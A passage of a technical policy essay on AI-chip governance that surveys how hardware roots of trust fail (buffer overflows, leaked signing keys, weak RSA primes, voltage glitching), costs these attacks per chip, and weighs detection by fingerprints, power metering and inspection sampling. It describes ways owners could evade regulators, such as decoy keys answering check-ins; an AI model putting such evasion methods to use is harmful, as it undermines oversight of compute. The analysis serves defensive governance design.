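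The attacker needs access to the USB port and a way to restart the device in recovery mode. Unlike a voltage glitch, an overflow does not depend on luck, so an attack that works on one affected device should work on the others. Console owners soon used the flaw to run Linux on the Switch, according to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*.

NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2018) stressed that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely, even on a device connected to the internet. This does little to reassure a regulator who worries about owners, because the need for physical access does not make an attack expensive. If a technician who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes on each chip, the work costs $5 per chip, and one person could get through 10,000 chips in about five months. For chip governance, the flaw is a class break, even though somebody has to handle every device.

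An administrator can exploit a flaw such as EntrySign from software, without even connecting a cable. One command can then reach every server in a data centre.

The Tegra flaw is weak evidence about the H100's boot ROM. According to NIST, it affects processors released before 2016. The H100 came years later and has a different security design. The flaw does show that an experienced chip company can ship a simple programming error in code it can never replace.

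### Secrets that one leak exposes

If thousands of devices rely on the same secret, an attacker who obtains it once can send it to anyone, and attacking another device takes no more work than copying a file. What the attacker can do depends on whether the secret decrypts firmware or signs it.

Around the turn of 2026, somebody allegedly leaked the ROM keys of Sony's PlayStation 5. Sony built these keys into the console's processor, so it can change them only in consoles it hasn't made yet. Harper, in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak*, wrote that the keys let hackers decrypt the bootloader and, through that, control which software the console runs. Tom's Hardware more cautiously reported that the keys, if genuine, would let people decrypt and study the bootloader but would not unlock the console by themselves.

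Tom's Hardware's reading fits the usual design, in which encryption keeps outsiders from reading the firmware and a signature keeps them from replacing it. The device needs a decryption key to run the firmware, while the private key that makes signatures stays with the manufacturer. Someone with only the decryption key can read the genuine firmware and look for bugs in it, but the console will still reject a modified version.

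Research on AMD's server processors illustrates the difference. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) decrypted firmware for the security processor in AMD's Zen 3 chips and learned from it how AMD derives its attestation keys. But they needed a voltage glitch to run their own code.

The exception is a device that uses one secret key both to decrypt firmware and to check that it is genuine, because anybody who has the key can make firmware that passes. AMD made a related mistake when its microcode loader relied on a key that every processor contained. Tom's Hardware wrote that the PlayStation's boot ROM uses the leaked keys to make sure the bootloader is valid, so Sony may have done something similar.

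If the keys in an AI chip only decrypted firmware, leaking them would make the next bug easier for everyone to find, but it would not immediately break any of the five guarantees.

#### Leaked signing keys

A leaked signing key does much more harm. In 2023 a ransomware group published files it had stolen from the computer maker MSI, including private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware that an Intel-based computer runs at start-up. A computer maker burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses when it builds the machine, and the machine then accepts any firmware signed with the matching private key. After the leak, anyone could sign firmware for the affected MSI models. MSI could not replace the key in machines it had already sold, because nobody can rewrite the fuses.

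On an AI chip, a leak of this kind would defeat every limit that firmware enforces, but attestation evidence might still reveal the forged firmware. If the boot ROM still measured the firmware correctly and derived its keys from that measurement, as in DICE, a verifier would see an unfamiliar measurement. But if the chip reported only a version number that the signer chooses, the forged firmware could pass as the newest release.

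PKfail, which the security company Binarly disclosed in 2024, shows how widely one key can spread. Many computers use a master key called the Platform Key to help decide which start-up software to trust. The firmware supplier AMI included a test key in the sample code it gave computer makers, labelled it as untrustworthy, and expected each maker to replace it. Several did not, and they shipped hundreds of models with the same key, whose private half later leaked.

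PKfail was easier to repair than the MSI leak because the Platform Key is in firmware that an update can change. It also let computer owners do little new, since they can usually change the key or turn off the check anyway. PKfail matters for chip rules because a secret in shared sample code or a shared component can affect several vendors at once, while a regime might expect a class break to stop at one vendor's model.

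### Keys that an attacker can calculate

An attacker can sometimes work out a private key from the public one, even if nobody leaks it. This happened with RSA, an older signature system. An RSA public key contains N, the product of two large primes, p and q, and anyone who can recover p and q can calculate the private key. If the primes are well chosen, recovering them from N takes an infeasible amount of computing.

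*When RSA Fails* (2025) describes ROCA, a 2017 vulnerability in security chips from Infineon, whose chips also had the later EUCLEAK flaw. The primes they generated followed a predictable pattern, which made it much easier to recover them from the RSA modulus N. ROCA compromised more than 750,000 Estonian identity cards. It also affected YubiKey 4 login devices and the Trusted Platform Modules in many laptops, which are separate root-of-trust chips.

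The cost per key is hard to place on a scale with the other attacks, because it depends on the key. An attacker has to repeat the calculation for every device, and longer keys need far more computing. Some badly made keys take almost none. According to *When RSA Fails*, a researcher named Böck reported in 2023 that he had recovered the primes of some keys in use in under a second, because p and q were too close together. A method that the mathematician Pierre de Fermat described in the seventeenth century is enough for such keys. It uses the identity

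N = ((p + q)/2)² − ((p − q)/2)²

If the primes are close, (p + q)/2 is only slightly larger than the square root of N, so the attacker finds it within a few guesses. For example, the square root of N = 10,403 is just under 102, and 102² − 10,403 = 1, which is 1², so the primes are 102 − 1 = 101 and 102 + 1 = 103.

Unlike the other attacks, these don't require the attacker to touch the chip or risk destroying it. A chip sends its public key to the verifier as part of its evidence, so anyone who has seen that evidence can start calculating the private key. If a manufacturer generated AI chips' device keys with this flawed method, the regulator would lose the identity guarantee, and every guarantee that depends on it, for the whole product line. Enforcement would still work unless the licensing authority had generated its own key with the same method, in which case an attacker could calculate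 that one key and forge licences for every chip.

### One processor's key for many machines

Some attacks need physical work on only one device to affect a whole fleet. Buhren and Krachenfels's attack on the AMD Secure Processor, which signs attestation reports, is a well-documented case.

The Secure Processor's boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a memory chip on the server's board and checks it against a stored hash. The researchers put their own key on that memory chip and briefly lowered the processor's voltage during the check. When this worked, the boot ROM accepted their key and, from then on, any firmware they had signed with it.

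The equipment cost about $42: $30 for a microcontroller and $12 for a device that writes to the memory chip. The attack required soldering two wires to the board, and preparing a server with a Zen 3 processor took less than four hours. The equipment then ran unattended, restarting the processor about 1,100 times an hour. On average it succeeded after 13.5 minutes on a Zen 1 processor and 46.5 minutes on a Zen 3, though successes came unevenly, so some waits could be much longer. At the same pace, Bliss's 1-in-10,000 odds would mean an average wait of almost nine hours.

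The processors also seem to withstand repeated attacks. The team made 486,695 attempts on the Zen 3 processor, of which 170 succeeded. An owner who attacked thousands of such chips would probably lose few of them.

To run altered firmware on a particular server, an attacker has to glitch that server. But they can also buy one AMD processor, extract its device key and use it to sign false reports about machines they have never touched. A customer who checks only that a genuine AMD processor signed the report will accept it.

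AMD's earlier versions of this technology limited the damage slightly when one server moved a protected virtual machine to another. They accepted only keys from the same processor generation, so a key from a Zen 2 chip was useless against a Zen 1 server. They might also require the data centre's operator to certify the key. AMD's newer version ties keys to firmware version numbers, but the researchers got around this by giving their own firmware the highest possible number, 255. The boot ROM then provided secrets from which they could calculate the Zen 3 chip's key for every version.

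As with the Intel key in TEE.fail, one extracted key works for a whole fleet only if the verifier accepts any genuine chip. If the verifier instead checks each chip's own identity against a register, the attacker has to attack every chip separately. This requires no change to the hardware.

To bypass a usage limit, an attacker must still repeat the same glitch on each chip, whatever rule the verifier follows, because a key from one chip does not make another chip skip its licence check.

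Attacks can also become easier after they are first demonstrated. In 2021, extracting these secrets from a Zen 3 server processor required a soldering iron. By 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* had extracted the root seed from the same generation of processors using software alone.

### What an attack adds to the price of a chip

An owner who attacks chips in bulk pays for developing the attack, for the work on each chip and for the chips that the work destroys. Let F be the development cost, n the number of chips attacked, c the cost of work per chip, y the share of chips that survive in working order, and V the value of a chip. The cost per working chip is

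(F + nc + n(1 − y)V) / (ny)

This is how much the attack adds to the price of a chip. Buying and attacking n chips costs F + nc + nV and leaves ny working chips. Dividing the total by ny and subtracting the ordinary price V gives the formula above.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a chip owner spends $5 million developing a per-device attack and uses it on 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each. Carrying out the attack costs another $2,000 per chip, or $20 million in total, and destroys 10% of the chips, a loss of $30 million. The total cost is $55 million, or about $6,100 for each of the 9,000 chips that still work, and more than half of that comes from the destroyed chips.

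Suppose a class break costs the same to develop, but needs $5 of work per chip and destroys no chips. The total for 10,000 working chips is $5.05 million, or $505 each.

The number of chips makes a large difference, because it spreads the development cost.

| Chips attacked | Per-device attack, added cost per working chip | Class break, added cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $61,100 | $50,005 |
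| 1,000 | $11,100 | $5,005 |
| 10,000 | $6,100 | $505 |
| 100,000 | $5,600 | $55 |
| Any number, once the attack is public (F = 0) | $5,600 | $5 |

A smuggler with a hundred chips would not develop either attack, since each would add more than the price of a chip to the cost of every chip. If somebody else publishes the method, the development cost disappears. The per-device attack still adds $5,600 per chip, but the class break becomes practically free, even for the smallest buyer. Console hackers and academic researchers usually publish their methods, and security researchers often release their code so that others can check their results. Buhren and Krachenfels, for example, released their attack code under an open-source licence.

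#### When even the expensive attack fails to deter

The extra $6,100 is only about a fifth of the illustrative chip's price. The attack is worthwhile if the buyer values a working, unrestricted chip at more than the combined cost of about $36,100. A laboratory that cannot get such chips legally may value them at far more.

The deterrent also weakens in relative terms as chips become more expensive. For a $60,000 chip, the attack would add about $9,400, or 16% of the chip's value instead of 20%. Development and labour make up a smaller share of the added cost as the chip's value rises. But the added cost never falls below a ninth of that value, because with a survival rate of 90%, the owner ruins one chip for every nine that work.

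Ansari argues that protection against companies and well-funded private groups need not be perfect as long as evading the rules costs more than complying with them. That standard suits a company that can buy a licence but would prefer not to pay for it. Buyers whom export rules exclude altogether can't comply at any price, so the standard doesn't fit them. Their alternatives to evasion are older chips, domestic chips, chips rented abroad or none at all.

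The per-device attack might do little to hinder a rich opponent, by a rough calculation. Petrie treats a covert project with $1 billion as the main threat to the embedded off-switch. If such a project spent its whole budget on chips at $30,000 each, ignoring buildings, power and networking, it could buy about 33,000. If it also had to develop and carry out the illustrative per-device attack, it would end up with about 28,000 working chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, estimated earlier at 2.9 million H100 chip-days, would then take 104 days instead of 87.

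The project would also need time and people to carry out the attack. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That is probably right for attacks that cut into a chip and alter its wiring, but it is less convincing for voltage glitches. The AMD attack takes four hours of preparation per server, so attacking 10,000 servers would take 40,000 hours, or about six months for forty technicians. It might take less time if the settings for one processor helped them find the settings for the next.

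The formula leaves out the important risk that someone notices the attack. Working on thousands of chips takes staff, space and a supply of replacements, and each additional person could reveal the operation. A class break avoids most of that risk as well as the labour.

### What makes the next chip more expensive

In the illustrative case, a designer who wanted the attack to double the price of a chip could either raise the cost of the work per chip from $2,000 to $23,500 or leave that cost unchanged and reduce the survival rate from 90% to about 54%. For a valuable chip, destroying more of the attacker's stock can therefore be as effective as making the work many times more expensive.

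O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between tamper-resistant and tamper-respondent measures. Tamper-resistant measures make an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not for every relevant one. Tamper-respondent measures react to an intrusion, for example by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure. The right reaction depends on the guarantee. Deleting the device key protects identity, because the owner has nothing left to copy, but the chip can still compute. To protect a usage limit, the reaction has to stop the chip from working. If that reaction is too sensitive, power supply faults will destroy honest customers' chips.

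#### Detecting and surviving glitches

Buhren and Krachenfels recommend protecting against voltage glitches with circuits that monitor the power supply, which are already common in smart cards. They consider an Nvidia patent promising. It describes a chip divided into areas with independent power supplies, where each area monitors the voltage of the others. They warn that a particular detector might still miss some shapes of glitch.

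They are sceptical of two seemingly more obvious measures. AMD could authenticate the commands sent to the voltage regulator, but an attacker could replace the regulator. AMD could also move the regulator inside the processor, but attackers can disturb a chip with electromagnetic pulses without touching its power supply.

Software can help against all of these. The boot ROM can make each important check twice, confirm that every loop ran to its end, and count its steps to detect skipped ones. It can also represent "valid" and "invalid" with numbers that differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit can't turn one into the other. These precautions slow the code, and no model of possible faults is complete.

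The Xbox One combined several such protections, so an attacker needs two precise glitches instead of one, and far more attempts. The comparison with AMD's processor is not exact, since the two attacks targeted different code, but it suggests that a careful boot ROM can greatly increase both the effort to develop an attack and the work needed per device. Attackers eventually broke the Xbox One's protections after 12 years, but an AI chip may lose its commercial value well before that, so a delay of this length could be enough.

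#### Making a successful glitch less useful

A designer can also reduce what an attacker gains from each successful attack. Buhren and Krachenfels propose that AMD derive its attestation keys from a hash of the firmware, a DICE-like remedy that *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* later suggested too. Their glitch would then be useless for forging evidence, because the boot ROM would still hash the attackers' firmware and derive keys that no verifier recognises.

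Deriving keys from a hash of the firmware would probably not stop an attack like Bliss. Buhren and Krachenfels made the boot ROM accept the wrong key, but it then ran normally. Bliss takes control of the boot ROM before it derives any keys, so an attacker might be able to supply the genuine firmware's hash and obtain the genuine keys. Hashing also doesn't protect a usage limit, because the altered firmware runs either way.

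The embedded off-switch repeats its blocks many times across each chip, which increases the work needed to disable it. Petrie estimates that an attacker with a focused ion beam would have to make thousands of precise edits per chip. Ansari doubts that a block of about 40,000 transistors has enough room for defences against cheaper attacks, such as glitch detectors and circuits that hide its secrets from power measurements. The smart-card industry has found that such defences take up a lot of area and power.

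#### Raising the cost of the first attack

Designers can also try to make the attack harder to develop. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) explains that an attacker may have to reverse-engineer a smart-card chip, sometimes layer by layer, with much the same equipment its makers used. Even so, the attack may cost only a fraction of what the chip cost to develop. A chip would count as extremely secure if the cheapest successful attack cost hundreds of millions of euros.

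That protection is weaker against an owner with more chips. In the illustrative per-device case, raising the development cost from $5 million to $200 million would lift the added cost per working chip from about $6,100 to about $27,800 for an owner attacking 10,000 chips, enough to almost double the price of each chip. For an owner attacking 100,000, the added cost would rise only from about $5,600 to about $7,800. Once a method becomes public, later attackers pay nothing to develop it.

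None of the physical defences would have stopped the Tegra attack. A buffer overflow causes no voltage drop to detect, and an attacker can send data through a port without opening an enclosure. Physical defences don't protect against a leaked signing key or primes that follow a pattern either. The manufacturer has to prevent these failures before it builds the chips, by reviewing the boot ROM, testing its key generator and guarding its keys.

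Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the most serious threat from a state. An agency that inserted a backdoor during a chip's design or production would give every chip in the production run the same weakness. It would have a class break from the day the first chip left the factory, without doing further work on individual chips or losing any.

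## Which failures could a governance regime detect?

Even a cheap attack isn't worthwhile for an owner if the regulator is likely to notice it. An attack can leave several signs that a regulator could detect remotely, but a careful owner can suppress most of them because the regulator usually gets its information about a chip from the chip itself.

### What each failure looks like from outside

The most common sign would be a missed check-in. A chip stops checking in if its owner smuggles it abroad, ruins it while extracting its key, or unplugs it after disabling its usage limit. But it also stops when its power supply fails. If 1% of 10,000 registered chips are out of service at any time, about 100 miss their check-ins on an ordinary day, and 20 smuggled chips won't stand out among them. They become noticeable only over weeks, as the broken chips return to service.

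A regulator can detect a copied device key if the same key answers from two distant places. Suppose landmarks in Singapore and Frankfurt each send a challenge and receive a correct answer from the same key within a millisecond. An answer that fast must come from within 150 km, and no chip can be that close to both cities, so at least two devices hold the key. This works only if both devices answer, and an owner trying to avoid detection would let only one of them, the decoy, answer.

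A change in the delay suggests that a chip has moved or that an internet provider has changed the route. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the delay can't rule that out. An owner could slow the chip's answers from the first day, so that a later move doesn't change the delay. A fixed limit, like the 10 milliseconds in the Singapore example, makes this harder, because the slowed answers must also meet the limit.

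Old or altered firmware is easier to detect because it shows up in the attestation, as long as the boot code still measures the firmware correctly. The usual innocent explanation for an old version is a late update.

Electricity meter readings can reveal false usage reports. If each chip draws 700 watts at full load, a hall of 1,000 chips reported as idle should not be drawing 700 kilowatts. Physical attacks can also break a seal or scar a circuit board, but someone has to inspect the hardware in person to find the damage.

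### Failures that give no remote sign

Three failures can avoid every remote sign that comes from the chip.

- A decoy answers each check on time with an extracted key, while the original chip works elsewhere and never contacts the regulator. The regulator sees one key answering from one place.
- Altered firmware runs on the chip, but the root of trust reports the genuine measurements. The usage totals can match the declared work exactly.
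- An owner disables the usage limit on a machine with no network connection. If the chip is on a register, the regulator will at least miss it. If it isn't, or if a decoy answers in its place, nothing looks wrong.

In all three cases, the regulator relies on something the owner has already compromised or can withhold. Other signals don't have this weakness.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What the regulator has to trust |
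|---|---|---|
| Reported firmware version | Old or unknown firmware | The chip's boot code and device key |
| Reported usage | Work beyond a licence | The chip's counters, signing firmware and device key |
| Timed signature | A moved chip | The device key, and the landmark's clock and position |
| Missed check-in | A missing or disconnected chip | That nobody else holds the device key |
| GPU fingerprint | A substitute chip | That nobody can imitate the chip's physical quirks |
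| Power draw | Undeclared work or missing chips | The meter |
| Seal or circuit board | Physical tampering | The seal and the inspector |
| Reports from staff | Any deliberate breach | The people who know about it |

### Fingerprints in place of keys

The fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose in place of keys rely on manufacturing differences between GPUs of the same model, which an owner can't simply copy to another device. Their test runs one thread on each of the GPU's many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors. Each thread repeatedly tries to read a shared counter and add one to it, and the numbers the threads read show the order in which they arrived. That order varies between GPUs, so the full list of numbers serves as a fingerprint.

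A single fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so Tee and Happel start each run from a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long they wait. Before a chip goes on sale, its fingerprints for many random seeds are recorded. The regulator later sends the chip an unused seed from that set and compares the chip's fingerprint with the recorded one.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 GPUs, which are closely related to the H100. Each GPU ran the test ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and the other two as later checks. Matching each check to the closest fingerprint on record identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is 98.5%.

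That is a promising result from a small test. If 1.5% of honest chips failed each check, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 1,500 false alarms per round, and Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more runs per chip. The right GPU was also always among the candidates, whereas a regulator would have to recognise a device that isn't on record, which is harder.

Tee and Happel say further work has to establish whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts, changes in temperature and years of use. It also has to show that an owner can't simulate the chip. Each run takes 2.9 seconds, so an owner could collect nearly 30,000 fingerprints a day from a chip before moving it, and try to build a model that predicts the rest.

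The record would also be slow to build. A daily check for five years would use 1,825 seeds, and at eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would need about 12 hours to fingerprint each chip. The record would have to stay secret too, because anyone who stole it could give a decoy the right answers.

#### Seconds against milliseconds

The fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds, which causes a more immediate problem for location checks. Forwarding a challenge from Singapore to Hainan and back adds about 13 milliseconds, less than half of one percent of that time. An owner could hide the detour by running the GPU slightly faster than normal. Tee and Happel acknowledge the general problem and note that any variation in the running time would also give an owner room to move the chip.

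A decoy in Singapore with the copied key could pass even a check that combines a timed signature with a fingerprint, by answering the timed challenge itself and forwarding the fingerprint request to the real chip. The check would still help the regulator, because the owner could no longer run the real chip on an isolated machine, and the chip would have to stop work whenever a request arrived.

#### Topology certificates

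Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use a different fingerprint, the time each streaming multiprocessor takes to reach various regions of memory. Their program measures these times and puts a summary of them into a certificate, together with measurements of network delay. They designed it for customers who rent a GPU and suspect that the provider has switched it for another.

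On a consumer GPU under full load for six hours, every later map was almost perfectly correlated with the first. The program also told two GPUs apart without error, but they were different products with different numbers of multiprocessors. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that such methods can distinguish two chips of the same model. Tee and Happel's test, though small, is therefore more relevant to a regulator with thousands of H100s on its register.

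The certificates are better at showing what kind of chip is present. The older V100 has a single memory domain, the H200 has two partitions, and the newer B200 has two dies with a measurable delay between them. An owner who substituted old GPUs for smuggled new ones would have trouble reproducing the new chips' pattern.

Alpay and Alpay used 168 internet measurement probes to check the B200's location. They placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest probe measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds. This puts the machine within 79 km of that probe if the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, as Alpay and Alpay assume, or within about 120 km under the safer assumption that it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

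Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint stops an owner from passing off a nearby machine as the real one. But the probes timed a network port on the host computer, not an answer from the GPU, so an owner who controls the host could make the timing and the map come from different places. An owner could also save the map and replay it, because it hardly changes; Tee and Happel's seeds address this weakness. Alpay and Alpay recommend the certificate for cooperative hosts. The certificate does not show that the firmware is genuine, and a host can refuse to run the program.

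### Signals from outside the chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes comparing a data centre's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. Because a power meter doesn't rely on the chips' firmware, this comparison can expose some of the failures that leave no other remote sign. For example, if a hall that should contain 1,000 busy GPUs holds only one computer with their keys, it will draw a few hundred watts instead of 700 kilowatts.

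An owner could respond by wasting electricity. Burning 700 kilowatts all year costs about $600,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while 1,000 chips cost $30 million at the illustrative price used earlier. A meter is therefore most useful when an inspector can also check what is using the power.

Small violations are hard to detect by measuring power use. If an operator declares 10,000 chips and hides another 500, the data centre's power draw rises by about 5%, which an imprecise estimate would miss. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

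*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding sensors, as well as network taps that intercept the data passing between chips. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, and the regulator could choose a supplier it trusts. Baker and colleagues expect these devices to work best where a small share of undeclared computing would do little harm. Close estimates might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, but one per server rack would be enough for rougher estimates. A tap is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the regulator has the key, and tapping all the traffic would mean redesigning hardware next to the chip.

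A regulator could also send a GPU puzzles that need its parallel processors or its fast memory, and time the answers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on an older data-centre GPU. Running a language model at the same time slowed the answers, and a larger model slowed them more. An unusually slow answer from a supposedly idle chip could therefore reveal hidden work, even if the firmware reported none.

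Sending puzzles to every registered chip at once would also expose an ordinary computer that held a thousand keys, because it couldn't do the work of a thousand GPUs. But the method identifies only the model of GPU, so another chip of the same model can answer. The smuggled chips could also solve the puzzles themselves and send their answers through the decoy, which would add only milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators of use and don't claim they are proof.

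### Tamper evidence instead of tamper-proofing

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill or budget to defeat it. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but doesn't stop it.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for chip governance, at least against states. A state with a semiconductor laboratory can cut into a chip and alter its circuits, and no vendor has shown that a chip can withstand that. Ensuring that attacks leave traces is a more realistic goal. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The agency also relies on accounting, cameras and seals, and it checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons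 for AI Treaties* (2023). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes arms-control seals with unique identifiers, which make it harder to swap a broken seal for a new one.

The comparison has limits. Ansari points out that border guards can detect radioactive material but not chips, and that the IAEA works only with the consent of the countries it inspects. Tamper evidence also deters only owners who fear discovery. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish covert attackers, who will spend heavily but want to avoid detection, from open attackers, who don't mind being detected. A data-centre company that wants to keep buying chips belongs in the covert group, but a smuggler who has already moved the chips to a country that admits no inspectors has little reason to fear detection.

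With some enclosures, a regulator could detect the damage remotely. In one design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip derives a key from tiny physical variations in its enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer produce the key and fails its check-in with the regulator. But the enclosure would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat, and any false alarm might interrupt a training run. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about ten a year.

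#### What an inspector would do

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a chip inspection. The inspector visits the data centre, or the owner sends the chip to a neutral site. The inspector confirms that the serial number matches the one requested, reads the chip's logs, and checks whether anyone has tampered with the parts that verify its firmware.

Some of these steps still rely on the chip, and a compromised chip may report a false serial number or false logs. Reading the serial number printed on the hardware helps, and so would a GPU fingerprint. The fingerprint test takes 2.9 seconds, but that doesn't matter if the inspector runs it on their own bench with no network connection, because a distant chip can't supply the answer.

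### How many chips an inspector has to see

An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip to catch a large violation. Suppose an owner has N chips and has altered k of them, and the inspector picks m at random. The chance of picking at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses the same formula to audit data. For a fleet of 10,000 chips, it gives the following sample sizes.

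| Altered chips | Inspections for a 95% chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | About 60 |
| 100 | About 290 |
| 10 | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* uses a simpler formula that allows the inspector to pick the same chip twice. The formula therefore slightly overstates the number of inspections needed, giving about 3,000 for ten altered chips.

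When many chips have been altered, the size of the fleet hardly matters. If an owner has altered 5% of a million chips, about 60 random inspections would still probably find at least one. Sampling therefore suits violations that need many chips. Ten unlocked H100s would take almost 800 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so missing them would barely weaken a usage limit. But ten chips could be enough for a laboratory to develop a class break or extract a shared secret, and random inspections would probably miss them.

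*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* applies similar reasoning to training runs, proposing that each chip occasionally log a hash of the part of the model in its memory. If an owner of 100,000 H100s did a training run of roughly 10²⁶ operations, inspecting about 60 of the owner's chips a year would give a 90% chance of finding, within 30 days of the run's end, one that took part. Catching runs a tenth of that size among ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

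#### Attacks that leave no mark

All these numbers assume that the inspector recognises an altered chip on seeing it. If the inspector recognises only a share q of the altered chips, the chance of catching at least one is about

P ≈ 1 − (1 − qk/N)ᵐ

If 500 of 10,000 chips are altered, an inspector who recognises every altered chip needs about 60 inspections. One who recognises half of them needs about 120, and one who recognises a tenth needs about 600. If the attack leaves nothing to recognise, no number of inspections is enough.

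*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* claims that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. That is plausible for ion beams and probes, but much less so for other attacks on roots of trust. Exploiting the Tegra flaw required only a USB cable, and exploiting EntrySign required only software. The TEE.fail interposer fits into a memory slot and can be removed afterwards. The EUCLEAK attack damages the casing but not the chip inside, and the glitch on AMD's processors needs two wires soldered to the circuit board, which leaves the processor unmarked.

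An inspector could look for the effects of such attacks instead. They could test a usage limit by withholding a licence and seeing whether the chip stops. They could check for altered firmware by reading the board's storage with their own equipment. Both tests fail if the owner has time to restore the genuine firmware, so the inspector has to arrive at short notice.

Neither test can detect that a key has been copied, because copying it may leave the chip unchanged. An inspector can only discover that the chip isn't where the decoy reports it to be.

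Inspectors may have to destroy chips to find changes hidden in the silicon. *TPAD* (2015), a study of hardware Trojans (malicious circuits added to a chip), considers inspections that destroy every chip they examine. If only one of 10,000 chips had a Trojan, inspectors would have to destroy 99% of the chips for a 99% chance of finding it. If a compromised factory had put the same Trojan in every chip, destroying a few would be enough. Sampling therefore works well for the supply-chain backdoors that worry Ansari most, if inspectors know what the genuine circuit should look like. O'Gara and colleagues warn that Trojans are becoming harder to find as chips grow more complex.

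#### Chips that the owner never presents

An owner can also avoid detection by failing to produce the chip the inspector asks for. If the rules count a missing chip as a violation, the calculation still works. With 500 chips missing out of 10,000, a random list of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The calculation stops working if the owner can always say that a missing chip is away for repair.

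*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that inspectors arrive at random times with little warning, and that they watch the exits during a visit to stop anyone moving chips from one room to another. It also suggests requiring owners to keep each chip for a minimum period between receiving it and shipping it, so that they can't claim to have just sent it away.

Sampling chips from a register can't reveal unregistered ones. To find those, inspectors have to count the chips in each server room, compare the building with its declared plans, and look for undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues think inspections would struggle to find well-hidden sites, and put more weight on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

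Those sources work best against attacks that need many people, such as glitching thousands of servers one by one. They are less likely to expose a software class break. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people needed to develop and run AI systems, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

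## Which failures could a governance regime survive?

After a regulator learns of a flaw, the affected chips keep computing, and until somebody repairs them, the regulator has no good reason to believe their evidence or rely on their limits. A regime survives the flaw if it can restore justified trust before owners could do anything important with that computing power, such as finish a large training run, or if it can cap the amount of computing power at risk. A serious bug that the vendor fixes in a week may therefore do less harm than a lesser one that takes a year to fix.

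### The order of recovery

If the flaw is in firmware that the vendor can update, recovery takes five steps:

1. The vendor releases a patch and owners install it.
2. Each chip raises its minimum firmware version, so its owner can't reinstall the flawed one.
3. The vendor certifies new keys that the flawed firmware could never have obtained.
4. Verifiers refuse evidence signed with the old keys.
5. The regulator revokes any chip whose deeper secrets the owner may have copied, because an update doesn't replace those.

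A verifier that rejects old evidence before owners have had time to patch cuts off honest customers along with dishonest ones. If it waits too long, it keeps accepting evidence that anyone with the exploit can forge.

New keys and a higher minimum version protect different guarantees. A chip that is rolled back to flawed firmware gets only the old key, so it can no longer produce acceptable reports, but it can still compute. If the flawed firmware lacks a working usage limit, only the higher minimum version stops the owner from running that firmware.

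#### How firmware could fake its own update

Suppose version 4 of a chip's firmware has a flaw that lets the owner run altered code, and the vendor fixes it in version 5. If the chip signs everything with one permanent key and gives its firmware version as a number in the report, the altered version 4 can write "5" and sign the report. The regulator would then wrongly conclude that the chip had been updated.

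AMD's early SEV processors, with their permanent keys, had this problem. According to *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, AMD could withdraw the key that authenticated the old firmware and make processors require firmware signed with a different key. But a remote customer couldn't confirm that a given processor was running the new firmware.

The researchers proposed making the device key depend on the firmware version. The boot ROM would mix the fused secret S₀ with V₁, the version of the security processor's operating system. That operating system would then mix the result with V₂, the version of the SEV firmware:

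S₁ = F(S₀, V₁)

S₂ = F(S₁, V₂)

This resembles DICE, with a version number in place of a hash of the code. The boot ROM reads V₁ from the firmware's signed header, so the owner can't edit V₁, and the chip makes its signing key from S₂. A verifier requests the certificate that matches this chip and the required versions from AMD's server. Altered version 4 firmware can report that it is version 5, but it has only the version 4 key, so its signature doesn't match the version 5 certificate. AMD could also stop issuing certificates for versions with known flaws.

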